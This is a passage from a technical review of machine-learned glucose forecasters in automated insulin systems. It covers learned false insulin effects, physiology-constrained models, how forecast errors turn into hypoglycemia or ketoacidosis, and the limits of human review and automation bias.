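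The Shapley evidence is weaker than a formal proof. The method assumes that the inputs are independent, but insulin and carbohydrate are correlated, and this correlation is what leads models to learn false drug effects. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, also warns that correlated inputs can distort such scores. The total is also only two standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence, though the spike at five minutes is harder to dismiss.

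They also tried to repair the data instead of the model. One approach discarded days with unusual carbohydrate intake, assuming that a suspiciously low total meant unrecorded meals. The other used the Hovorka model to find glucose rises that the recorded data didn't account for and inserted meals there, which increased the average from 5.34 to 6.65 meals a day. After the unusual days were discarded, insulin correctly appeared to lower glucose at one, two, three and four hours, but carbohydrate now appeared to lower it too at hours three and four. Inserting meals corrected the direction of carbohydrate's effect at all four hours, but insulin appeared to raise glucose at hour four. The false spike at five minutes remained after both repairs, as expected, because neither changes the habit of recording a meal and its insulin at the same moment.

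A smaller experiment shows that the model with the lower error can be the one that has learned a false drug effect. In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of the same recurrent network on six weeks of one person's data. The first had a fixed layer in front that processed insulin and carbohydrate in a physiologically sensible way. The second took the raw inputs and wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose. The first version's root mean square error was 21.67 mg/dL 30 minutes ahead and 33.45 mg/dL 60 minutes ahead. The second version's errors were slightly lower, at 21.43 and 33.16 mg/dL, so anyone selecting on error alone would have picked it.

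### Six forecasters and one extra dose

*PMB-NN* (October 2026) is the most direct comparison, because it tested both accuracy and direction in six models trained for the same people. The data cover six to eight weeks for each of 25 users of automated insulin delivery, mostly older adults. Every model forecast glucose 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead. Basal insulin was missing from the earlier part of each recording, so the study reports that period separately.

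Four of the models were ordinary neural networks. They took three hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate history, along with the time of day and estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate still active. The LSTM and the GRU are recurrent networks, which read the history step by step and carry a memory forward. The transformer, the design behind most language models, compares all parts of the history with one another. The convolutional network slides small filters along the history.

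The fifth model is a single physiological equation:

dG/dt = −k_G × (G − G_b) − S_I × IOB + k_carb × COB

The left side is how fast glucose (G) changes, in mg/dL per minute. The first term on the right pulls glucose back toward a personal operating level, G_b. The second lowers it in proportion to the insulin on board (IOB), and the third raises it in proportion to the carbohydrate on board (COB). In each five-minute step, about 2 percent of the insulin and 4 percent of the carbohydrate become inactive, and any new dose or food adds to the totals. Fitting the equation to a person means finding k_G, G_b, S_I and k_carb. The last two can't go below zero, so extra insulin can never raise the glucose forecast.

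For a person at 200 mg/dL with 2 units of insulin on board and no food, the study's median values for periods with basal records (G_b = 168, k_G = 0.0088, S_I = 0.078) give a glucose fall of 0.44 mg/dL per minute, or about 2 mg/dL per five-minute cycle. The first term, the pull toward the operating level, accounts for most of this fall at 0.28 mg/dL per minute, and the insulin term accounts for the other 0.16.

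The sixth model, the PMB-NN itself, combines the equation with the convolutional network. Training adjusts both at once to minimize

(network forecast − measured glucose)² + (network forecast − equation's forecast)²

averaged over the training data. The second term penalizes the network for disagreeing with physiology. After training, the network makes the forecasts alone.

For the direction test, the researchers took moments when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, added a correction bolus of up to 2 units to the inputs and ran each model again. A model passed if its forecast did not rise. The table gives the median pass rate at 2 units, with the median forecast error in mg/dL (with basal records / without them).

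| Model | Passed direction test | Error at 30 min | Error at 60 min | Error at 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1% | 17.5 / 18.9 | 24.4 / 25.2 | 31.2 / 30.7 |
| GRU | 11% | 15.8 / 17.3 | 23.0 / 24.8 | 30.3 / 32.9 |
| Transformer | 41% | 16.0 / 18.7 | 24.3 / 26.1 | 30.1 / 31.5 |
| Convolutional network | 71% | 16.2 / 16.7 | 23.7 / 24.5 | 30.5 / 31.3 |
| PMB-NN | 85% | 16.2 / 15.4 | 25.0 / 24.2 | 30.2 / 31.8 |
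| Physiological equation | 100% | 18.9 / 16.6 | 28.0 / 25.7 | 33.5 / 33.2 |

The GRU had the lowest error at 30 and 60 minutes when basal records were available, but it typically failed the direction test in 89 percent of windows. The LSTM almost never passed, yet it had the lowest error two hours ahead in the periods without basal records. Since an unchanged forecast counts as a pass, a network whose forecasts did not depend on insulin would have scored 100 percent.

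The equation passed every time because its signs rule out failure, but with basal records its forecasts were 3 to 5 mg/dL worse than the best network's. The PMB-NN was more accurate than the equation in all six settings, and significantly more accurate than every ordinary network at 30 and 60 minutes without basal records. In the other settings, its accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs, so the penalty reduced its accuracy little or not at all.

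Adding carbohydrate at low glucose was a far easier test, and every model got the direction right nearly every time. This is probably because people usually eat rescue sugar without insulin, so the records show the sugar's effect on its own.

The study covers one brand of pump and sensor, and the researchers trained each network only once. The pass rates could differ with another random start. A gap as large as the one between 1 and 85 percent is unlikely to disappear, but the models in the middle might change order.

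### The right direction with too little effect

A model can pass the direction test without having learned how strong insulin is. Two additional units of insulin lowered the PMB-NN's median forecast for one hour later by 3.9 mg/dL. Under the straight-line rule, a quarter of that insulin, or 0.5 units, has acted by then, so the example patient's glucose should have fallen by 0.5 × 40, or 20 mg/dL, out of an eventual 80. Insulin starts more slowly than the rule assumes, and people vary, but a fall of 3.9 mg/dL is still very small.

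The response also depended on how the insulin entered the data. When the researchers added the 2 units to the insulin on board instead of entering a new bolus, the forecast fell by 0.36 mg/dL and moved in the right direction in only 57 percent of windows. The drug is the same to the body, but the network receives it through different inputs. A bolus is a distinct event in the records, while insulin on board mostly repeats information already in the recent glucose curve.

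The physiological equation doesn't rescue the PMB-NN here. For 2 added units, the equation gives an extra fall after t minutes of

2 × S_I × (e^(−t/240) − e^(−k_G × t)) ÷ (k_G − 1/240)

With the median coefficients used above, that comes to about 6 mg/dL after an hour. The largest fall is about 9 mg/dL, after two hours and 40 minutes. So the insulin effect is weak even in the equation that was meant to train the network on it.

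Confounding can explain this too. S_I has a lower limit of zero, but it can still shrink. If glucose rises from food or other causes hide much of insulin's effect in the records, a small S_I fits them better than a realistic one. Joint training may make this worse because it adjusts the coefficients to agree with a network trained on the same records. When the researchers refitted the equation directly to resampled days of data, the operating level and the return rate were stable for everyone, but S_I was stable in only 72 percent of fits with basal records and 83 percent without them.

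The size of the predicted response matters for dosing because a controller that underestimates insulin's effect will order too much insulin, even if it gets the direction of the effect right. *PMB-NN* reports the size of the response but sets no pass mark for it. A reasonable pass mark would need an independent estimate of how strongly insulin acts in the patient, such as a clinician-checked correction factor.

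### Building physiology into the forecaster

Several methods try to keep a model from learning false drug effects, either during training or through the model's design. They differ mainly in whether they are proven to prevent these effects or only make them less likely.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-constrained weights | More insulin never raises the forecast, for any input | Some flexibility; up to 2 percentage points of accuracy in M3 |
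| Physiological penalty | Nothing; right directions become more common | Little accuracy; the two training goals conflict |
| Constrained Gaussian process | The right direction for each single forecasting step | A cautious limit that can distort the strength of insulin |
| Symbolic wrapper | Forecasts stay within a known distance of a physiological model | A larger worst-case error; the physiological model's mistakes |
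| Network that mirrors physiological equations | Components that engineers can check one by one | Dependence on a simulator for training data |

**Sign-constrained weights** are the simplest method. An insulin dose affects the forecast through chains of weights, and the sign of the product of a chain's weights is the sign of the effect. In M3, the first weight on every insulin input must be zero or negative, and every later weight must be zero or positive. If a chain has weights of −3 and 2, each unit of insulin lowers the forecast by at most 6 through that chain. Whenever a training step pushes a weight to the wrong side of zero, the program sets it back to zero. More insulin therefore never raises the forecast for any input, even one unlike anything in the training data, which testing can't establish. However, a network whose insulin weights are all zero also satisfies the rule, so this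 guarantee doesn't cover the size of the effect.

The penalty in the PMB-NN works differently, because training can accept a violation of the equation if it improves the fit enough. The researchers measured the conflict by comparing the directions in which the two goals would move the network's weights, on a scale from +1 (full agreement) to −1 (exact opposition). The medians were −0.90 with basal records and −0.83 without. For most of training, fitting the measured glucose and following the equation therefore required almost opposite changes to the network, and the result was a compromise. An extended version also fitted the equation directly to measured glucose and halved the weight on agreement. It forecast better at high glucose when basal records were available, but it got the direction right less often in three of the settings tested.

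A Gaussian process forecasts by comparing the current case with earlier ones, and it gives a margin of uncertainty with each forecast. In *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built one for people who inject insulin several times a day. Its forecast is the sum of a straight line and a flexible curve. The curve could make predicted glucose rise with insulin in places, so they calculated a limit on its steepness and required the line to slope downward by more than that limit. If the curve's slope is at most 12 mg/dL per unit of insulin in either direction, a line with a slope of −15 keeps the total slope between −27 and −3.

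The paper describes this condition as equivalent to having the right sign, but proves only that it is sufficient, because the proof assumes the worst possible combination of past cases. The condition can therefore rule out models that were already correct, or make a model's insulin effect stronger than the data support.

Cai and colleagues ran the method on records from 40 hospital patients with type 1 diabetes and 55 with type 2, starting from just two days of data per person. Nearly all its forecasts responded in the right direction, compared with 67.8 percent (type 1) and 59.4 percent (type 2) for an ordinary Gaussian process. The constraint also improved accuracy in the type 2 group, where the average error after meals fell from 41.3 to 34.2 mg/dL. With so little data, building in the fact that insulin lowers glucose helped more than leaving the model to learn the direction of the effect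 from the records.

The proof covers a single step of 15 or 60 minutes. To forecast a whole curve, the program feeds each prediction back in as an input, and the constraint doesn't restrict how earlier glucose affects the next step. A wrong response could in principle return through this feedback, which may be why the figure is nearly, but not exactly, 100 percent.

The symbolic wrapper comes from *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2022). The method starts with a trusted model, such as a set of physiological equations. An algorithm picks representative points from the data, called memories, and divides the possible inputs into cells around them. In each cell, the program samples the trusted model to estimate its lowest and highest forecasts. The wrapper then keeps the neural network's forecast within that range. If the range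 is 90 to 110, the wrapper changes a forecast of 200 to 110 and leaves a forecast of 104 unchanged.

This limits the difference between the two models' outputs to L times the size of the largest cell, where L is the fastest rate at which the trusted model's output can change. It doesn't guarantee direction, because within a cell the forecast could still rise from 95 to 105 as insulin increases, and only smaller cells reduce the possible violation. Sridhar and colleagues prove that if the original network was always within ε of the truth, the wrapped version stays within 2ε plus a term that shrinks with the cells. A network whose largest error was 20 mg/dL could therefore have an error somewhat above 40 after wrapping. The argument also assumes that the real system stays close to the trusted model, which is doubtful for a person who is exercising or ill. In tests on a car, drones and an artificial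 pancreas, the wrapped networks conformed better than ordinary and penalty-trained ones by at least an order of magnitude.

The last method changes both the network's structure and the data it learns from. *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the equations of a diabetes simulator with ten small networks. Each network receives only the quantities that appear in the equation it replaces. The one for insulin in the blood, for example, receives the current blood insulin level and the insulin arriving from under the skin, so a meal can't influence it. Because the networks correspond to known processes, the researchers could formally verify them one at a time.

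They trained this general model on 323,400 simulated days, in which insulin came up to 45 minutes late and some doses were deliberately too large or too small. Insulin therefore no longer followed food in a fixed proportion, which removes the ambiguity in the lunch example. Giving real patients that much badly timed insulin would be unsafe, so the data has to come from a simulator, and the network learns the insulin strength that the simulator's designers wrote into its equations.

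Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues turn the general model into a copy of a particular person by adding another network trained on that person's real records. Across 394 such copies, time in range averaged 75.1 percent in simulation and 74.4 percent in the real data, while time below 70 mg/dL was 2.5 percent in simulation and 3.0 percent in the real data. Similar averages don't show that a copy predicts the right effect for a single extra dose, and the personal network learns from the same kind of records that caused the confusion. A direction test on the finished copy, with the personal network switched on, would show whether the false effect had come back.

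## How a wrong forecast becomes a fatal dose

Suppose the example patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL at noon and would stay there, but the model forecasts 240. The controller orders (240 − 120) ÷ 40, or 3 units of insulin. Those 3 units would nominally lower glucose by 120 mg/dL, which would take it to zero. The actual fall would be smaller because the body resists it, but the dose is still far too large.

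Three units would have been the right dose if glucose had been heading for 240 mg/dL. At noon the patient is only 50 mg/dL above the threshold for hypoglycemia, so the margin is 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25 units.

### One bad cycle or six

How much of the 3 units enters the body depends on how the pump delivers them. A system like GlucOS would spread the dose over 30 minutes, running the pump 6 units an hour faster than usual. By 12:05, the pump would have delivered 0.5 extra units. If the next forecast is correct, the program cancels the rest, and the half unit lowers glucose by about 20 mg/dL, to 100, which the patient probably wouldn't notice. The pump would deliver all 3 units only if the false forecast persisted for six cycles in a row.

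A system that gives the correction as a bolus delivers all 3 units at once and can then only withhold basal insulin. The table shows how much withholding it helps, assuming that each dose acts evenly over four hours and that a missing unit raises glucose as much as an extra unit lowers it. Both pauses last three hours, the time it takes to withhold 3 units at 1 unit an hour.

| Time | Basal continues | Basal paused at noon | Basal paused at 1 p.m. |
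|---|---|---|---|
| 1 p.m. | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| 2 p.m. | 60 | 80 | 65 |
| 3 p.m. | 30 | 75 | 50 |
| 4 p.m. | 0 | 75 | 45 |
| 5 p.m. | 0 | 100 | 75 |

The patient's glucose never falls below 75 if the controller detects the mistake immediately, but if detection takes an hour, it spends about three hours below 70 and reaches 45. Withholding insulin, like delivering it, takes hours to have its full effect, so a late pause mostly raises glucose after it has passed its lowest point. Some pumps also resume insulin too early for this case. The review *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes a suspension function that stops basal insulin for at most two hours and then resumes the programmed rate.

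*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* (Pinsker, Bartee and colleagues, 2021) measured real pauses in ten adults with type 1 diabetes. Their pump stopped insulin when it predicted a glucose level below 85 mg/dL within 30 minutes. Nobody became hypoglycemic in 52 pauses without food, which lasted 41 minutes on average. In the longer of these pauses, glucose rose by an average of 23 mg/dL from its lowest point. This is close to the 27 mg/dL expected from the example, in which a 41-minute pause withholds about 0.7 units of insulin. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the rise may have had other causes.

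### Food and the body's own defenses

Sugar raises glucose faster than pausing insulin does. The example patient takes one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, so 30 grams would balance the 3 units. In seven of the pauses that Pinsker and colleagues studied, staff also gave carbohydrate, about 10 grams on average. Those pauses lasted longer, at 70 minutes, and glucose rose by 55 mg/dL. Outside a clinic, sugar helps only if the patient or someone nearby notices the problem while the patient can still swallow.

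A healthy body defends itself against low blood sugar in three steps. It stops making insulin, releases glucagon (a hormone that makes the liver release glucose) and then releases adrenaline. *Awakening from Sleep and Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (Gabriely and Shamoon, 2007) explains that type 1 diabetes damages all three defenses. The body cannot switch off insulin that came from a pump, the glucagon response weakens soon after the disease begins, and the adrenaline response declines over time.

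The remaining defenses also start later, at lower glucose levels. *Glycaemic thresholds for counterregulatory hormone and symptom responses to hypoglycaemia* (Verhulst, Fabricius and colleagues, 2022) combined 63 studies in which researchers lowered people's glucose in steps. Adrenaline typically began to rise at 61 mg/dL in people with type 1 diabetes, compared with 68 in people without diabetes, and symptoms began at 54 instead of 61. Sweating and trembling began at about the same level as confusion, although doctors often assume that they come first and leave time to act. A patient may therefore become confused just as the first warning signs appear. Many of the studies used high insulin doses, which may have affected the responses.

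If glucose keeps falling, poor concentration progresses to confusion and, in the worst cases, seizures or coma, according to *Brain glucose metabolism during hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes*. Insulin also moves potassium from the blood into cells, and untreated low blood potassium can paralyze breathing or disturb the heart's rhythm, according to the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for NovoLog, a rapid-acting insulin approved for use in pumps. The label also warns that hypoglycemia can return after a patient seems to have recovered, so the patient may need to keep eating and stay under observation.

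Most people survive even a very large insulin overdose if treatment comes early. *Intentional overdose with insulin* (Mégarbane, Deye and colleagues, 2007) followed 25 patients in a Paris intensive care unit who had injected far more than a pump would give as a correction. Twenty-one recovered well, two died and two survived with serious brain damage. The median delay before treatment was 2 hours for those who recovered well and 9 hours for the other four. Treatment after more than six hours was strongly associated with death or serious brain damage, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because only four patients had these outcomes. The amount of insulin injected did not differ significantly between the two groups. Patients needed intravenous glucose for a median of 32 hours.

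A 3-unit error is different because the dose does determine whether the patient becomes hypoglycemic at all. Once glucose is dangerously low, though, the time until someone responds matters in both cases. The example patient's error is therefore most dangerous at night, when nobody is awake to notice symptoms or eat.

A patient can have severe hypoglycemia even when the controller predicts a low and suspends insulin beforehand. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* reports two such cases in adults. In both, the system lost its wireless connection after the suspension, an hour before the episode. Exercise earlier in the day probably contributed to one case, and extra insulin that the user delivered by mistake while changing the tubing probably contributed to the other. Both adults recovered fully.

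### When the model has the direction wrong

After a single false forecast, a sound controller cuts the insulin when sensor readings fall. But if the model has learned that insulin raises glucose, the controller can respond to the same readings by giving more.

Suppose a predictive controller uses a model with the right size of effect but the wrong sign, so it predicts that each unit will raise the example patient's glucose by 40. Glucose is 100 and the target is 120, so the controller gives 0.5 units, but glucose falls to 80. The gap is now 40, so the controller gives 1 unit, and glucose falls to 40. The next dose would be 2 units, because each correction doubles the patient's distance from the target.

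This calculation assumes that each dose finishes acting before the controller gives the next one. A real controller doses every five minutes, so it could add much more insulin before the first dose had its full effect. The model also fails at high glucose. At 200, it predicts that any insulin would make things worse, so the controller withholds even the basal supply and continues to do so as glucose climbs.

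The simpler design, in which a learned model only makes the forecast and ordinary code divides by the correction factor, is partly protected because the code never orders a correction dose when the forecast is below the target. But the model can still wrongly forecast that insulin will raise glucose. Suppose glucose is 120 mg/dL and the patient has 1 unit on board, which will lower it to 80. A sound controller would pause basal insulin. If the model instead adds 15 mg/dL for every unit on board, as in the lunch example, it forecasts 135, and the code orders another 0.4 units. That insulin raises the next forecast further. Eventually the falling sensor readings should bring the forecast down and stop the extra doses, but by then the patient has more insulin on board than before.

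These are calculations, not observed accidents, and a learned model rarely has the wrong sign everywhere. But the networks that Kushner and colleagues tested violated the rule most strongly at normal and low glucose, where extra insulin is most dangerous.

### 288 decisions a day

A system that sets a dose every five minutes makes 288 × 365, or 105,120, decisions a year. If *p* is the chance that a decision rests on a dangerously false forecast, the expected number of such decisions per patient is

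105,120 × *p*

If 1 in 10,000 forecasts were dangerously wrong, each user would get about 10.5 dangerous forecasts a year. At 1 in a million, each user would get one about every nine and a half years, but 100,000 users would together still get roughly 10,500 a year. Both rates are hypothetical, and most of these errors would probably cause no harm, because one bad cycle delivers little insulin in a system that adjusts the basal rate.

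The harm depends on whether the errors occur in a row. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that any given six consecutive cycles would all be wrong would be 1 in 10²⁴, so a patient would essentially never receive the full 3-unit overdose through a basal adjustment. If the same 10.5 errors a year always came in runs of six, because each run had a single cause that lasted half an hour, the patient would get almost two full overdoses a year at the same average error rate.

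Errors of this kind are likely to cluster. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes how a learned model can keep making wrong predictions, with no loss of confidence, in conditions outside its training data. For insulin, these conditions last much longer than one cycle. Venugopalan and colleagues mention exercise, when muscles take up glucose without needing insulin, and a pump needle that has hit a vein, which makes the insulin act much faster than usual. In both cases the model is wrong at noon and, for the same reason, again at 12:05. The patient is also more vulnerable than usual, since each unit lowers glucose more or sooner than the controller expects.

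An average error rate can hide failures that occur in unusual conditions. If those conditions make up 1 percent of all cycles and the model fails in 1 percent of them, the failures add only 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. Every user of a product may have the same model, so a change that affects many people at once, such as a new type of sensor, could cause the same errors for all of them.

Challen and colleagues recommend that a medical program make no prediction when its confidence is low or its inputs are unlike its training data. That works for a program that reads scans, but an insulin pump can't just stop, because giving no insulin is also a dosing decision. The pump needs a fallback, such as the patient's usual basal rate.

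### When the forecast is too low

If the model forecasts a glucose of 60 mg/dL when it would stay at 120, the controller withholds basal insulin. Missing one cycle leaves the example patient about 0.08 units short, which raises glucose by about 3 mg/dL. If the error continues, glucose reaches 200 after four hours and 280 after six, by the straight-line rule.

The main short-term danger is diabetic ketoacidosis, not high glucose itself. Without insulin, the body breaks down fat, and the liver turns it into acids called ketones. These build up in the blood faster than the body can neutralize them, which can be fatal. Most people who inject insulin have a long-acting type in their bodies that gives some protection. Pump users usually have no long-acting insulin, as the UK guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* points out, so an interrupted supply can lead to ketoacidosis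 very quickly. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls* says that ketones can develop within four to six hours.

*Brain functions and cognition on transient insulin deprivation in type 1 diabetes* (Creo, Cortes and colleagues, 2021) describes this process under supervision. The researchers kept the glucose of 14 people aged 14 to 28 stable with intravenous insulin, then stopped it for an average of 5.4 hours. Glucose rose to an average of 259 mg/dL, ketones increased, and bicarbonate, which neutralizes acid in the blood, fell. The participants' fine movements slowed, and they improved less than a comparison group when they repeated attention tests. The researchers kept the period short because of the risk of ketoacidosis, but some of the adolescents still had substantial disturbances. Intravenous insulin disappears faster than insulin under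 the skin, so a pump user would probably have somewhat longer before these effects appeared.

Hospital records confirm that interrupted insulin delivery causes emergencies outside the laboratory. *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* counted 306 admissions for ketoacidosis over ten years at a Norwegian university hospital. Pump failure caused 24 of them, three in people with automated insulin delivery. The study can't show the risk per user. These were equipment failures rather than false forecasts, but the body responds to missing insulin the same way whatever the cause.

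A safety rule that only blocks high doses doesn't prevent underdosing. A limit of 2 units would reduce the noon overdose from 3 units to 2, but it would still allow a dose of zero in every cycle. Protecting against underdosing requires a separate rule, such as one that restores basal insulin after a set time or alerts the user when glucose stays high. That rule can't simply force insulin delivery, because withholding insulin is the correct response when glucose is actually low.

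### What makes a drug dangerous to automate

Whether a dosing error kills depends on the margin between a useful dose and a harmful one, how fast the drug acts, how long it keeps acting after delivery stops, how soon someone notices, and whether a treatment can reverse the effect. The table compares insulin with four other kinds of drug. The insulin times come from the FDA label. The other entries come from general pharmacology, and the details vary with the dose, the patient and how the drug is given.

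| Drug | Danger of too much | Danger of too little | Speed | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin under the skin | Hypoglycemia | Ketoacidosis | Peaks in 1 to 3 hours, lasts 3 to 5 | Sugar, intravenous glucose or glucagon |
| Norepinephrine, a vasopressor that raises blood pressure in shock | Very high pressure, irregular heartbeat, poor blood flow to limbs and gut | Organs lose their blood supply | Starts and wears off within minutes | Usually reducing the infusion |
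| Propofol, an anesthetic | Breathing stops, blood pressure falls | The patient wakes during surgery | Starts within about a minute, wears off within minutes after a single dose | No antidote; staff support breathing and blood pressure |
| Opioids for pain, such as fentanyl | Breathing stops | Severe pain | Starts within minutes through a vein, can last for hours | Naloxone, which can wear off before the opioid |
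| Warfarin, which prevents blood clots | Bleeding, including in the brain | Clots and strokes | Takes days to build up and to wear off | Vitamin K; clotting factors in an emergency |

The margin between a safe and a dangerous dose of insulin is narrow. *Massive Levemir (Long-Acting) Insulin Overdose*, a report on a different case, mentions a patient who died after a nurse gave ten times the prescribed dose. An overdose can also go unnoticed until symptoms start, and it can become a crisis the same afternoon. In a series of insulin poisonings in the *Proceedings of Réanimation 2017, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress* (2017), symptoms from rapid-acting insulin typically started after an hour and 45 minutes.

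Norepinephrine acts faster than insulin, but an excessive dose is easier to correct. If a controller gives too much, blood pressure rises within minutes, a monitor shows the rise, and a lower infusion rate soon brings the pressure down. However, a patient who depends on the drug can die within minutes if the controller gives too little, so a limit on high doses alone would be even less adequate for norepinephrine than for insulin.

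The danger of propofol and opioids depends mainly on who is nearby. An anesthetist expects the patient to stop breathing and has a ventilator ready, so the lack of an antidote to propofol matters less in an operating room. The same dose could kill someone who was alone. Naloxone works against opioids, but someone else has to give it to an unconscious patient.

People have the most time to catch a wrong dose when the drug is warfarin. The error usually takes days to have its full effect, and a routine blood test can reveal it before the patient bleeds. An automated system that set a new warfarin dose once a day could therefore wait for a pharmacist's approval with little added risk. An insulin correction could not wait several hours, because it is meant to lower high blood sugar promptly.

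## What is lost when nobody checks the dose

Insulin systems that recalculate every five minutes can't wait for a pharmacist to approve each dose, so their designers give up some human checking. How much they give up varies, and people use "human in the loop" for both a doctor who works out the dose independently and a user who taps "OK".

### Four levels of human involvement

| Level | What the person does | Example |
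|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts, changes or rejects each dose before the patient gets it | Hospital software that recommends insulin doses to physicians |
| Supervision | Watches the automated system and can stop it at any time | Closed-loop anesthesia |
| Alert afterward | Learns of a problem once the drug is in the body | An insulin system that wakes its user with a low-glucose alarm |
| None | Has no part in the dose and gets no warning about it | Most overnight insulin adjustments |

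In *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), its guidance for manufacturers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the example of an anesthesia machine that adjusts a drug infusion in response to the patient's brain waves. The anesthetist stays in the room and can take over, but doesn't approve each change. The FDA warns that people can watch a machine less closely once they trust it, lose track of the patient's condition, and get worse at decisions they no longer practice.

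The level of human involvement in a commercial insulin system changes over a day. At lunch, the user enters the carbohydrates and approves the dose by confirming the bolus. In the afternoon, the user can look at the readings and switch the automation off. Omnipod 5, for example, has a manual mode that disables its algorithm, according to its FDA clearance documents (2025). At night, the user only responds to alarms.

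When a chatbot advises a patient, it is less clear whether anyone checks the dose. A patient who asks how much insulin to take and reads "2 units" still has to inject it, so technically a person approves the dose. But a patient who asked because they didn't know the answer has little basis for rejecting it, and no clinician sees the exchange.

### What a reviewer can know

A reviewer can catch a hallucinated prediction only by knowing something that contradicts it. Suppose the system shows the example patient a forecast of 200 mg/dL for one o'clock and asks permission to give 2 units. If the patient isn't planning to eat lunch, they know the forecast is wrong and can refuse. A physician who sees the same request can check that 80 ÷ 40 is 2, but would have to ask about lunch to check the forecast.

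Some errors about a drug's effect are easier to see than others. If a model has learned that insulin raises glucose and recommends another unit when the patient's glucose is 80 mg/dL and falling, any trained reviewer should stop it. If the model merely underestimates insulin's effect and recommends 2 units where 1.5 would be enough, the dose looks normal. Human review is therefore better at catching gross errors than moderate ones, which matter more if the system repeats them all day.

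In the editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, hospital pharmacists and researchers Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026) argue that human review becomes a formality unless reviewers have enough time, the relevant records, training, and an institution that supports them when they overrule the software. They would require both a pharmacist and a prescriber to check AI advice on insulin, opioids and anticoagulants. They present this as a proposal, still untested in practice, for AI agents that recommend or order drugs, not for insulin pumps.

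### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. The clearest measurements come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

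| Readers | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The table somewhat overstates the harm, because it compares wrong advice with correct advice instead of no advice, and correct advice probably raised the scores in the middle column. Suggestions were also wrong in 30 percent of the later cases, a much higher share than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors could be harder to catch, since a reviewer who has seen 500 good recommendations has less reason to doubt the next one.

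*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold over baseline, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below baseline. The tenfold figure is presumably a ratio of odds, because no probability above 10 percent can rise tenfold. The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify, and that showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. A glucose forecast is hard to verify for anyone who doesn't know the patient's plans.

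Newer experiments use language models. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 randomized study, gave radiology residents invented breast-imaging cases with AI risk estimates. The more highly trained residents had about a tenth the odds of automation bias that the less trained residents had (odds ratio 0.09), but only 20 residents took part, so the true difference could be much smaller. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians followed a language model's diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong.

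People also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had access to a language model. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. But the physicians with access had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for the others, and the difference was not significant.

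A human reviewer can approve a dangerous dose or reject one that the patient needs. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 insulin doses, of which 10 are dangerously high. A reviewer who stops half of the dangerous doses and mistakenly rejects 2 percent of the others prevents 5 overdoses and blocks about 20 doses that patients needed. That is worthwhile if an overdose could kill and a blocked correction dose means a few hours of high glucose. It would not be worthwhile for norepinephrine, because too little can kill a patient within minutes.

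All of these experiments tested diagnosis or image reading. Reviewers may catch wrong drug doses at a different rate, which probably depends on the error. A tenfold overdose is easier to recognize than a misread mammogram, but a plausible dose based on a false forecast may be harder. Designers have ideas for keeping reviewers alert, such as displaying the model's confidence, tracking how often people overrule it, or making them pause before they accept its advice. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan found no reports of these measures being used in diabetes care in the literature up to the end of 2025.

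### 288 approvals a day

Even a perfect reviewer could not approve every dose from an automated insulin system. If each approval took 10 seconds, the user would spend 48 minutes a day on them and could never sleep for more than five minutes at a time. A nurse responsible for 20 patients would face 5,760 requests a day, or one every 15 seconds. Approving in batches doesn't work either, because a request that has waited half an hour is based on a forecast that predates the six latest readings.

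Instead of checking each dose, clinicians and users approve the settings in advance, including the basal rate and, in some systems, the glucose target. They can catch a target that is too low, such as 60 mg/dL, but they can't catch a false forecast that the model makes later, at three in the morning. A system can also alert users only when something looks unusual, as GlucOS does.

The strongest argument for leaving people out of each decision is that patients do better. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites a 2025 analysis of 65 randomized trials with 3,623 participants, in which automated delivery increased time in range by 11.74 percentage points, or about 2.8 hours a day. People who dose by hand miscount carbohydrates, forget corrections and sleep through high readings, and automation removes these errors.

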